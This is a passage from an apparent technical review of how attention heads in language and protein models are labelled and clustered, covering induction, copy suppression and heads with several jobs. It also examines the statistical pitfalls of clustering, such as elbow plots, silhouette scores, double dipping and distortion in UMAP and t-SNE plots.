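A head's induction score can also depend on how many tokens match. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* compares two induction heads in GPT-2 small, L5H1 and L5H5. L5H1 scored below 0.3 when only one token matched and above 0.7 when two or more did, while L5H5 scored about 0.7 even with a one-token match. With a cutoff of 0.5, L5H1 would count as an induction head only when two or more tokens matched. When the researchers shortened a long match in real text to one token, L5H1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still scored 0.43.

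An induction head that usually attends to a sink may still have only one job. A single rule covers both behaviours if the head attends to the induction target when there is one and to the opening marker otherwise. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, explains how a head could implement such a rule. The head only has to score its preferred kind of token higher than its default. The default then receives most of the attention whenever the preferred kind is absent. The researchers do not know how often heads work this way.

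Excluding sinks does not fully solve the problem for a census. The imaginary head described earlier gives 0.9 of its attention to the induction target on one token in ten, and 0.9 to the opening marker on the other nine. The 0.1 left over on each of those nine tokens adds up to 0.9, as much as the head gives to the induction target. If that remainder goes to ordinary tokens, induction gets only about half of the head's non-sink attention. The head then looks mixed, although it only does induction and is inactive the rest of the time.

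*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) responds to this dependence on input by classifying heads on the task under study instead of using published labels. It classifies 35–63% of heads as sinks, depending on the model. Its induction score measures attention to the earlier copy of the current token. If the score instead measured attention to the token that should come next, 13.1% of heads would get a different role on the same inputs.

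Another approach separates a head's usual behaviour from its response to a particular text. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, average the attention a head gives from each kind of token to each other kind across a large collection of text. They use these averages to predict the head's output in a given context, and treat the difference between the predicted and actual output as context-specific computation. On induction tasks and tasks taught by a few examples, this difference tended to be larger when the model had to rely more on its context. Ranking heads by their average difference put known in-context heads near the top, along with heads that track position or content. The ranking identifies heads whose output the averages predict poorly, but a researcher still has to work out what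 those heads do.

### From negative name movers to copy suppression

A label from one task can also be accurate on that task but too narrow. Head L10H7 in GPT-2 small was labelled a "negative name mover", one of two heads that attend to the correct name and lower its logit. It was unclear why training would produce a head that worked against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) looked for the head's role in OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

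They found that L10H7 corrects a common mistake. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", earlier parts of the model predict "Adobe" again, but the next word is "passwords". L10H7 attends to the earlier "Adobe" and lowers its logit. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression and define it in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context.
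2. The head attends to that token's earlier occurrence.
3. The head lowers the token's logit.

The same steps explain the name task. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared in the text, so L10H7 lowers the probability of "Mary" even though it is the right answer.

To check this on ordinary text, the researchers sampled from the 5% of predictions that L10H7 affected most, which accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. All three steps occurred in 80% of the sampled cases. Tests of the head's weights gave similar results. When the researchers passed each token in the vocabulary through the head's OV circuit, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most in 85% of cases. In the QK circuit, a prediction of a token matched that same token more strongly than any other for 96% of the vocabulary.

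They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's attention only to the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of these, they kept only the part of the output that lowered that token's own logit. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original using KL divergence, D, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

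effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head replaced by its average)

This accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the output, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most.

Copy suppression also explained the label "anti-copying", which came from a different task. Olsson and colleagues had used it for heads that locate a repeated sequence and make its usual continuation less likely. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 scored higher than any other head both on anti-copying, measured with random tokens, and on suppression in the name task. In other GPT-2 and Pythia models, the two scores correlated strongly among heads that scored positively on both. The negative behaviour was therefore not specific to the name task.

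The account also partly explains how later heads compensate when a researcher disables the name movers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this compensation to L10H7 and L11H10. Once nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, these two heads have little to suppress.

The broader label is well supported because McDougall and colleagues tested it on ordinary text, against the weights and by intervention. It still leaves nearly a quarter of the direct effect unexplained, and the experiment cannot show whether the unexplained part comes from a second job or from an imperfect description of the first. The researchers also could not predict exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses a token. They found signs of copy suppression in other models but did not work out the mechanism there.

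### Broader jobs in a larger model

HeadVis is a tool for browsing what a head does across a large sample of text. Luger and colleagues used it on heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models. The tool can split an attention score into contributions from pairs of learned features, one at the token that reads and one at the token it reads from, so users can find what a head matches even when the words have little in common.

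In one poem, an induction-like head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" has not appeared before, so this attention adds nothing to a literal induction score. The features show that the head has matched the "ee" sound at the end of both lines. Its OV circuit then copies the line break, as a literal induction head copies the next token.

Luger and colleagues found other heads that match translations, opposites, family relationships or corresponding positions in two lists, which they call fuzzy induction. Early induction heads in the model often copy literally, while those in middle layers tend to be fuzzier. A catalogue based on the literal score would therefore miss part of the behaviour, especially in the middle layers. Induction could be defined more broadly as matching any feature and copying what followed it, but this is harder to measure because a researcher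 must first know which feature to look for.

The second case is an "answer selection" head, which earlier work had studied on multiple-choice questions. In ordinary text, none of the examples that activated it most was a multiple-choice question. The head was also active when the model classified the sentiment of a text or followed a dialogue between two speakers.

Luger and colleagues looked for separate behaviours using principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the few directions in which it varies most. They applied it to the head's internal vectors for token pairs that had a large effect on its output. The points formed one continuous cloud. This is weak evidence for a single job, because groups can be separate in directions PCA leaves out.

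The head's weights are more informative. In every example the researchers examined, the OV circuit copied content from the attended token. The QK circuit seemed to connect content that the model had marked as relevant with a place where the model was about to use it. The particular features differed, and those for multiple-choice questions did not occur together with those for sentiment. But the head's key weights mapped the "correct answer" feature close to other features for relevant content, even though these features were nearly unrelated in the residual stream. This is what one would expect if the head applies one rule to many kinds of content.

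Luger and colleagues' "best guess" is that the head has a single job, but they are not convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and could not write a description precise enough to test on new ones.

### Unrelated jobs in one head

Other heads are harder to describe in this way. Luger and colleagues revisited an early-layer head previously studied for its role in deciding when to start a new line. It measures the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, it also links the pieces of years and long words that the model splits. For example, it attends from "776" to "1" in 1776, and it links "interpret" and "ability".

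These three behaviours cover most of the examples the researchers saw. The corresponding points form separate clusters when the researchers apply PCA to the head's queries, to its keys or to its outputs. The researchers coloured the points using simple rules about tokens, which played no part in the PCA. The clusters pass two of the tests for a real division, because there is a gap between them and different measurements agree. However, the queries, keys and outputs all come from the same head on the same examples.

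Even here, the names describe the behaviours only approximately. The feature analysis suggested that the head would respond to every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

*Successor Heads* (2023) describes another head with several jobs. Successor heads advance an item in a sequence, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday". This one also completes acronyms, copies earlier tokens and makes larger numbers more likely after smaller ones. Advancing a sequence was its most common behaviour, but acronyms and "greater-than" predictions made up a noticeable share of the cases where it helped.

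*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* tried to estimate how many heads do more than one task. The researchers trained an SAE on the combined outputs of the heads in each layer of GPT-2 small. Each learned feature had a section for each head, and the relative size of that section showed how much of the feature the head supplied. They inspected the ten features most closely associated with each of the 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks.

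The researchers checked one head, L10H2, without using the SAE. Its features had suggested that it copied digits and completed web addresses, so the researchers wrote test data for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing L10H2 did the most damage on both tasks.

The 90% figure is less certain than this example. It depends on a person's judgement of whether ten features are related, which may change if someone finds a rule that connects them. For example, an inspector might see ten features for unrelated words in a copy-suppressing head and conclude that it has several jobs. Ten features are also a small sample, so the researchers may have missed unrelated behaviour in some of the 14 heads. The survey shows that simple one-job descriptions are rare in GPT-2 small, but better descriptions could change its estimate of how many heads do unrelated jobs.

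### A partial explanation

Luger and colleagues' last case shows that a good result on a controlled test can make a head's behavior look tidier than it is. Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended mostly between places, people and teams, but in a confusing pattern. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, but only a little to Modrić, who did.

The researchers suspected that the head attends to items that do not belong. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other city, compared with 20% expected by chance. The vectors in the QK circuit fit this result. A country's query vector pointed away from the key vectors of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and was unrelated to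 those of foreign cities (+0.01). In the residual stream, a country and its own cities were mildly similar (+0.17), so the head's weights had reversed the relationship. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

The head behaved less consistently on ordinary text. Some of its examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. In one passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", where an earlier head had written features for Zambia copied from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used each of the other 51 African countries instead, the median attention was 0.27.

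Same-set suppression therefore predicted what would happen in a passage that had at first looked like a counterexample, but it explains only part of what the head does. A researcher who had seen only the 185 sentences could have confidently named the head and been wrong about much of its behaviour.

### Is there one function behind the variety?

A defender of the one-job view can reply that researchers often describe a head's behaviour at too low a level. A head may perform one abstract function even though the tokens it attends to and its effect on a particular answer vary with the input. Copy suppression is the best evidence for this view, and fuzzy induction also supports it. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports a possible further case, "general-purpose" heads that could improve translation across different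 word relations and languages when the researchers modified them. The paper suggests that these heads write some shared information but does not identify it.

The reply fails if the function is so broad that it fits any behaviour. "Moves relevant information to where it is needed" describes almost every attention head. Copy suppression is more specific, because it implies that L10H7 mostly ignores tokens the model is not already predicting and lowers the logits of the tokens it does attend to. If the head had worked differently, keeping only those two properties would have preserved little of its effect.

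The line-width head lacks this support for a broad description. Saying that it always connects a token to an earlier part of the same unit, whether a year, a word or a line, does not explain why it responds to 1986 and not to 1987, which the model splits in the same way. The description also fits poorly with the weights, because the features most closely connected with years in the QK circuit were all about years, whereas those in the answer-selection head covered many kinds of relevant content.

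A change in a head's effect on the answer is harder to interpret. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied heads that respond to examples of a task in the prompt. Some, called writers, supported the correct answer, and others, called cancellers, opposed it. In three Pythia models, removing the cancellers raised accuracy on two kinds of rule-learning task by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

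Some cancellers opposed the correct answer on one task but supported it on another. In Pythia-410M, L11H4 opposed the correct answer on both kinds of rule task. But when Wang removed it while the model was producing antonyms, the correct answer became slightly less likely, so the head had been helping. Removing a whole group of cancellers, including L11H4, had a much larger effect in the same direction. On questions about capital cities, the group still opposed the correct answer, while L11H4 alone had almost no effect.

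"Canceller" therefore describes a head's effect on a task and cannot be its general function. L11H4 may still follow one rule that helps with antonyms and hurts on the other tasks, just as copy suppression hurts on the name task and helps overall. Anyone proposing such a rule would need to predict the head's effect on a task that Wang did not use. The experiment changed both the task and the way of measuring the answer, which makes the reversal harder to explain.

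*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) goes further and argues that sorting heads under discrete names hides how they relate to one another. This is a fair objection to giving a head a single label without conditions, but it is weaker against a description like that of McDougall and colleagues, who report when the behaviour occurs and how much of the head's effect it explains.

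Luger and colleagues suggest a more direct test for heads that seem to have several jobs. For the line-width head, a researcher would build three heads, each performing one of its behaviours, and check whether together they reproduce the original. Nobody has yet done this. Success would show that the behaviours can be separated, but each new head might still do only part of a job that the model spreads over several heads.

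*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) offers some evidence that one job can be spread across several heads. It trained many small units to replace attention layers, and found that about 25% of the units drew on more than one original head. But each unit can write in only one direction. As Luger and colleagues point out, that can split a single behaviour such as copying into many units, so the percentage depends partly on the method. They know of no confirmed case in a real language model of a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together.

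## How can a cluster be told from a slice of a continuum?

Luger and colleagues judged from plots that the data for their line-width head formed separate clusters and the data for their answer-selection head formed a single cloud. A clustering algorithm replaces that judgement with a calculation, but it can return neat, repeatable and statistically significant clusters from data that contain no groups.

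### Three kinds of algorithm

Clustering algorithms treat each component as a point whose coordinates are its measurements. K-means needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes the steps:

1. Choose k starting positions, called centres.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

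The aim of k-means is to make the squared distances between points and their cluster centres as small as possible. It works well for round groups of similar size, but it may cut a long, thin group in half, and different starting positions for the centres can lead to different results.

Hierarchical clustering starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The result is a tree, which the researcher cuts at some height to get a set of clusters. The researcher also chooses a linkage, the rule for measuring the distance between two clusters, such as the distance between their nearest or their farthest members. The method assumes that small groups nest inside larger ones. It never undoes a merge, and Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025) note in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* that small changes in the data can therefore produce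 a different tree.

Density-based clustering groups points that lie in crowded regions separated by emptier ones. In DBSCAN, a common version, the researcher sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. Points with enough neighbours within the radius are core points. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with any other points within the radius of a core point, and the rest count as noise. The clusters can have any shape, and the algorithm can return a single cluster. But the same radius has to suit every group, and if it is too small, chance gaps will split a continuum into separate clusters.

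### A line with no groups

Suppose many points lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1. With k = 2, k-means puts its centres at 0.25 and 0.75 and cuts the line at 0.5. Rosenblatt and Roychowdhury (2018), in *Uniform distributions on curves and quantization*, prove that the best n centres leave an average squared distance of 1/(12n²) between a point and its nearest centre. With one centre, this is the variance of the points.

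| Clusters | Squared distance left | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 | 0% |
| 2 | 1/48 | 75% |
| 3 | 1/108 | 89% |
| 4 | 1/192 | 94% |

Splitting points spread evenly along a line into two equal halves explains 75% of their variance, so a paper reporting that figure for two clusters could sound convincing even if the data had no separate groups. The percentage also depends on the number of measurements per component. If the points evenly filled a ten-dimensional cube, cutting it in half across one side would explain only 7.5% of the variance.

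Many researchers choose the number of clusters by plotting the remaining error and looking for an "elbow", the point where adding clusters stops reducing it much. A plot of the errors in the table bends sharply at two clusters. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) shows that elbow plots look much the same for three well-separated groups, evenly spread points and a single normal distribution.

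Repeating the analysis on new samples doesn't expose the problem either. If a researcher draws 144 points at random from the line, the position of the cut has a standard deviation of only about 0.024, so the cuts from two such samples would agree on roughly 97% of points.

Von Luxburg gives the general result for an ideal version of k-means that always finds the best centres. As the sample grows, it becomes perfectly stable if there is a single best solution, whether or not k matches the number of real groups. It stays unstable if several solutions are equally good, usually because the data are symmetric in some way.

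Ordinary k-means can get stuck on a solution that is not the best, which makes instability more informative. If the data contain two well-separated groups and k is 3, k-means with suitably chosen random starts splits one group in about half the runs and the other group in the rest. Instability can thus show that k is too large. Stability is weaker evidence, and von Luxburg recommends comparing it with the stability found on data known to have no groups.

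### Tests for separate groups

The silhouette score measures how well each point fits its cluster. If a is the point's average distance to the other members of its cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the score is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1, and researchers usually report the average over all points. An evenly filled line cut in half averages 0.63, which is above the 0.5 that a common rule of thumb takes as reasonable evidence of structure. The score also cannot favour a single cluster, because it uses each point's distance to the nearest other cluster. In Schubert's tests, choosing the number of clusters by the best silhouette gave four for evenly spread points and three for a single normal distribution.

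The gap statistic allows for this by comparing the data with a null model, which is artificial data without groups. Let W be the sum of squared distances from points to their cluster centres. For each k:

gap(k) = average of log W in the null data − log W in the real data

A large gap means the clusters are tighter than they would be if the data had no real groups. For the line, the usual null model is another evenly filled line, so the gap stays near zero for every k.

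A clustering test is only as reliable as its null model. The usual null model spreads points evenly through a box, but a head's attention shares cannot fill a box because they sum to at most 1. For example, a head that gives 0.8 of its attention to the opening marker cannot also give 0.8 to the induction target. Heads could therefore differ from the null model without forming groups. Another option, shuffling each measurement separately across the heads, keeps the spread of each measurement but destroys the correlations between them, so an ordinary correlation may look like clustering.

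SigClust, another test, uses a single normal distribution as its null model. Keefe (2023), in *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters*, finds that SigClust often misses real groups when their sizes differ greatly, as with rare subtypes of a disease. Rare head types, such as the three Bloom filter heads in GPT-2 small, would pose the same problem.

A more direct test is to look for a dip in density between two groups. Hartigan's dip test measures how far a set of scores is from the closest distribution with a single peak. It can miss real groups, because two equally large normal distributions with the same spread merge into one peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

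The dip test also needs a single scale, which should come from theory or from other data. The line joining two cluster centres is a poor choice because the clustering algorithm has already separated the points in that direction. With 144 heads and at least 143 measurements of each, some direction almost always separates any two sets of heads perfectly, even sets chosen at random.

Researchers can also check whether the clusters predict something that wasn't used to form them. For example, they might cluster attention heads by their attention patterns, then measure how much removing each head harms the model. Agreement can vary between components. In *Identity crisis*, Yang, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) grouped cultured mouse neurons using only ion-channel genes and compared the groups with labels based on many more genes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, inhibitory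 neurons scored 0.77 and excitatory neurons 0.12.

Slices of a continuum can pass this test too. If the damage from removing a head rises steadily along the continuum, a two-cluster label explains 75% of the variation in damage, but the head's position explains all of it. The evidence for clusters is stronger if their labels predict damage at least as well as the original scores do, and if damage jumps at the border between clusters and changes little within each one.

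### Testing clusters on the data that made them

After clustering, researchers often use the same data to test whether the groups differ significantly, which statisticians call double dipping. For 144 points on the line, the means of the two halves differ by about 21 standard errors, so an ordinary t-test would give a tiny p-value. But that test assumes that the researcher chose the groups before seeing the data. Here k-means put the low values in one group and the high values in the other, which guaranteed a difference.

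Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrated the problem in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They drew 2,000 datasets of 100 points from a single normal distribution and divided each dataset into three clusters. A standard test comparing two of the clusters gave small p-values far too often.

Gao and colleagues tried splitting the sample. They clustered one part of the data, assigned the remaining points to clusters according to their three nearest neighbours, and tested only those remaining points. The p-values were still far too small, because the assignments depended on the values being tested. Interpretability researchers would make the same mistake if they clustered half the heads in a model and assigned and tested the other half this way. They could avoid it by keeping the cluster labels fixed and measuring the same heads again on new text.

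Gao and colleagues' correction calculates how often the cluster means would differ by at least the observed amount if there were no true difference, counting only datasets that would have produced the same clusters. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extends this approach to k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) extends it to differences in one measurement.

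Wu and colleagues add a little randomness to hierarchical clustering, which lets them compute a valid p-value for every merge and estimate the number of clusters. They ran the method 100 times on 30 points from two real groups, and by far the most common estimate was two clusters.

These corrected tests rule out noise but not a continuum. Their null hypothesis is that the clusters have the same true mean. If heads vary smoothly from one extreme to the other and clustering splits them in two, the halves have different means, so the test should reject the null hypothesis even though no gap separates the halves.

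Biologists have a similar problem when they look for cell types in single-cell data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Most popular clustering tools for these data do not test whether the clusters are statistically significant, according to *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data* (2025).

One remedy is to test each split in a hierarchical clustering. The researcher fits a statistical model that treats the cells on both sides of the split as one population, uses it to simulate new cells, and clusters those in the same way. She accepts the split only if it separates the actual cells better than clustering separates the simulated ones.

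This comes closer to testing for discrete types, because the model allows variation within a single population. But if the model fits a long or curved continuum badly, that continuum could be mistaken for two groups. A model built for cells describes gene counts, so interpretability researchers would need a different one for attention heads.

### What UMAP and t-SNE plots can distort

Papers often show clusters as separate coloured groups of points on a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE or UMAP. The t-SNE method converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges the points to match those probabilities as closely as possible. UMAP is also designed to keep neighbours together. In both, the user sets roughly how many neighbours to consider.

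In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared such plots with the original gene data. They listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the data and on the plot. The average overlap between the two lists was equivalent to fewer than 14 shared neighbours. The plots also distorted which cell types were close to each other, and changing the number of neighbours used to make the plots could move, merge or separate groups. At some settings, UMAP broke a continuous sheet rolled up in three dimensions into separate pieces.

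A plot that agrees with a clustering may not be independent evidence for it. Chari and Pachter point out that common software packages use the same nearest-neighbour network for both clustering and plotting. A false division in that network can then appear in both the clusters and the plot.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) that strongly separated data and barely separated data can produce identical t-SNE plots. This happens because adding the same amount to every squared distance does not change the plot. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between points in the same group and 9 between points in different groups. Points in different groups are then three times as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 1,000 to both squared distances makes them only 0.4% farther apart, but the plot shows the same islands. The order of each point's neighbours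 also stays the same, so the islands still reflect something in the data, but they don't show how wide the gap between the groups is.

For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures, the resulting plot preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as UMAP and t-SNE did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but argued that distance is the wrong thing to measure, because biologists use these plots to see which cells belong together. A cell's neighbours indicated its type correctly more than 90% of the time on the UMAP and t-SNE plots, but less than 62% of the time on the elephant. Because many of the original cell types came from clustering, they also simulated cells with known types, which UMAP and t-SNE separated but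 the elephant did not.

This is good evidence that the plots can show groups that exist, but the simulated cells came in types, so it does not show that the plots leave a continuum intact. Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores on the plots than in the original data. They suggest that the original distances may not be worth preserving, but a plot that widens gaps can mislead a reader who wants to know whether a gap exists.

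A poster at the Lorne Genome Conference (2025) offers some evidence about continua, reporting that UMAP and a related method preserved large-scale trends in cell development. It proposes printing a score beside each plot to show how much structure the plot preserves. Lause and colleagues accept that the plots distort distances. They recommend using the plots to form hypotheses, then checking these in the original data.

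### Small numbers of heads

Single-cell datasets often contain thousands of cells, but GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads and some toy models have 16. Running a model on more text makes the measurements of each head more precise but doesn't add heads.

Small samples have large gaps by chance. If 16 points fall at random on a line from 0 to 1, the largest gap between neighbouring points averages about 0.20. With 144 points, it averages about 0.04. A gap covering a fifth of the scale would therefore be unremarkable in a model with 16 heads but striking in GPT-2 small, which has 144.

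The gap of 0.375 below the five highest induction scores in GPT-2 small is far larger than either figure, but those averages assume evenly spread points. If most heads score near zero and a few score much higher, wide gaps are common among the high scores even when the high-scoring heads are not a separate type. A fair null model would need to have the same skew as the real scores.

Plots are also less informative with so few points. UMAP considers 15 neighbours by default, which in a 16-head model includes nearly every head. Pooling heads from several refits gives more points, but the researcher then needs to check that the clusters do not simply separate one training run from another.

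### Checking a published clustering

A reader can check most published clusterings of components as follows:

1. Find out how many components the researchers clustered, what they measured and on which inputs. If they clustered positions on a UMAP or t-SNE plot, look for the same groups in the original measurements.
2. Check how they chose the number of clusters and whether the method could have returned just one.
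3. Look for a comparison with artificial data that have no groups but the same number of points, skew and correlations. Without it, a high silhouette score or stable clusters could come from a continuum.
4. Ignore ordinary p-values for differences in the measurements that defined the clusters.
5. Look at the components near each border, on a scale chosen independently of the clustering. If there are many of them, the border is probably a cut through a continuum.
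6. Find a property that the researchers did not use for clustering, and check whether the cluster labels predict it as well as the original scores do. If the scores do much better, use the scores and treat the cluster names as shorthand.

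## What groups appear when heads are sorted by where they attend?

Since 2019, researchers have used algorithms to group attention heads by their attention patterns, and the groups often resemble categories that people had already named. Most of these researchers chose their measurements with the known categories in mind, and some chose the number of groups the same way, so the resemblance is often not independent support for the names.

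### Turning a head into a point

A head produces a different attention pattern for every text, and longer texts give larger patterns. Researchers usually make heads comparable in four steps:

1. Run the model on many texts and save every head's attention patterns.
2. Describe each pattern by a fixed list of numbers, called features, or compare two heads' patterns on the same text directly.
3. Combine the results over all the texts, usually by averaging. This gives one point per head, or one distance per pair of heads.
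4. Draw a map of the heads, run a clustering algorithm, or do both.

The second step limits the possible clusters, because two heads can end up in different groups only if they differ in some feature. The third step can hide a head that switches between behaviours, because switching can produce the same average as a constant mixture.

### Early maps of BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, compared patterns directly. They studied the 144 heads of BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, mainly on passages from Wikipedia. For each token, they measured how much two heads' attention weights differed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two rows of weights and M is their average:

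JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

Here D is the KL divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that have no attended token in common. Clark and colleagues summed the divergences over all tokens, then used multidimensional scaling to place the heads on a flat map where distances match the computed ones as closely as possible.

The researchers saw several clear clusters on their map of attention heads, without running a clustering algorithm. These clusters often corresponded to behaviours they had already described, and heads in the same layer tended to lie close together. The researchers labelled the map with those behaviours, which they had not used to calculate the distances between heads.

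This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two heads that each give most of their attention to the next token must have similar rows, so any category defined by an attention template will look compact on such a map. Gaps between the categories would be better evidence, but a two-dimensional map of 144 heads is poorly suited to showing them.

The distance measure also affects which heads look alike. It ignores how far apart tokens are, so a head that always attends one token back is equally far from a head that attends two tokens back and one that attends to the start of the text.

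Sinks can make heads with unrelated jobs look similar. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to a separator, a marker placed after each passage, apparently as a default for idle heads. If two heads do unrelated jobs, each on one token in ten, and attend to the separator the rest of the time, their average divergence is at most 0.2. Their shared default therefore places them close together on the map.

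Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, used a clustering algorithm to group the 384 heads of BERT-large. They ran the model on 1,000 samples from a question-answering dataset and computed 21 averages for each head: its attention to the current token, to each of four special tokens (the opening marker, the separator, the comma and the full stop), and to 16 windows at increasing distances. A t-SNE plot seemed to show four groups, so they ran k-means with four clusters. They then removed each type of head and measured how many questions the model still answered correctly. The full model scored 82.9%.

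| Type | Share of heads | Main targets of attention | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26% | Distant tokens | 79.9% |
| Diagonal | 26% | Nearby tokens | 4.6% |
| Dense and vertical | 34% | Distant and special tokens | 73.3% |
| Vertical | 13% | Special tokens | 81.4% |

Earlier studies in which people sorted pictures of attention patterns had already found diagonals and vertical stripes, and Guan and colleagues present the match as corroboration. However, they had designed their features around those findings. They measured special tokens separately because vertical stripes fall on them, and they used distance windows to distinguish diagonal patterns from dense ones.

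Guan and colleagues' clustering could not recover other known categories. Clark and colleagues had found four heads in BERT-base that gave most of their attention to the previous token and five that gave most of it to the next one. But Guan and colleagues' windows sum attention in both directions, and in a text of 160 tokens the nearest window reaches about ten tokens each way. Previous-token heads, next-token heads and heads that attend five tokens back would therefore look much the same.

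### What 95% stability shows

Guan and colleagues repeated the clustering ten times, each time fitting it to a random half of the data. Between 94.4% and 96.3% of heads stayed in the same cluster throughout, depending on which of four versions of BERT-large they used. They took this as evidence that the method is reliable.

The stability result shows that half the data is enough to assign nearly every head to the same cluster. But k-means can be just as stable on evenly spread points, so the result does not show that there are gaps between the clusters. Guan and colleagues also got stable results with three and five clusters, and preferred four because people could interpret them.

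Three of the four types look like parts of a continuum. The largest type, "dense and vertical", is a blend of the dense and vertical types. Dense heads are mostly in the early layers, blended heads in the middle layers and vertical heads in the later ones. Dividing heads into three groups by a single measure, the share of their attention that goes to special tokens, could produce the same result.

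The evidence for a separate group is stronger for the diagonal type. Removing it ruined the model's accuracy, while removing any other type lowered accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and the clustering had not used accuracy. This still does not show that the type is discrete, because Guan and colleagues did not remove equally large random sets of heads for comparison, or check whether a head's attention to nearby tokens predicts the damage as well as its type does.

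In their other intervention, they made the vertical heads attend equally to every token. Accuracy fell to 53.2%, although removing these heads altogether had hardly changed it. This is what one would expect of sink heads, which write little while attending to a marker but interfere with the rest of the model when made to attend to every token.

### Features that anticipate the answer

*Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* (Attention Motifs) keeps more of the variation within each head. It runs several language models on varied prompts, computes handcrafted features for each attention pattern, puts the features on a common scale and reduces their dimensionality with PCA. Each pattern becomes one point, so a head is a cloud of points instead of a single average. It then computes distances between the clouds and uses those distances to place the heads in a shared space. Interactive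 tools let users look for heads with similar patterns and inspect known classes of heads.

A cloud can show that a head switches between two behaviours, which an average would hide. But the handcrafted features still limit which differences can appear. If no feature records whether a token has occurred before, an induction head may look like any other head that attends to scattered distant tokens. Including many similar features also gives the property they measure more weight in the distances. If ten features measure closeness to the diagonal, for example, PCA will treat that property as a major source of variation.

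In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) built their expectations into the features more directly. They studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, two models trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. Proteins often contain the same segment twice, sometimes with a few changes, and the models can fill a gap in one copy by using the other. The researchers kept only the heads that consistently mattered for this task, 149 of the 1,152 in ESM-3 and 102 of the 648 in ESM-C.

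The researchers first looked at attention patterns by eye and noticed three behaviours. Some heads attended a fixed number of positions away, some attended to the matching position in the other copy, as induction heads do, and some attended to particular amino acids. They then defined a feature for each behaviour, added several other features, and ran k-means with three clusters. The averages in the table are for ESM-3.

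| Cluster | Heads in ESM-3 | Heads in ESM-C | Induction score | Fixed-position score | Amino-acid bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 99 | 62 | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.043 |
| Amino acid | 43 | 28 | 0.045 | 0.817 | 0.128 |
| Induction | 7 | 12 | 0.650 | 0.667 | 0.041 |

The clusters match the three behaviours the researchers had already seen, but each behaviour had its own feature. Pomerants and colleagues say they included a measure of how much a head's attention changes with context partly because it helps separate amino-acid heads from fixed-position heads.

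The researchers also chose to use three clusters for both models, partly because two tended to merge the fixed-position and amino-acid heads. Three clusters had the highest silhouette score for ESM-3, but two scored slightly higher than three for ESM-C. In ESM-C, the border between the fixed-position and amino-acid groups therefore depends on the researchers' view that they should be separate. They also report that every feature differs significantly between clusters, but they tested the same features they had used to form the clusters, so the p-values add little evidence that the groups are distinct.

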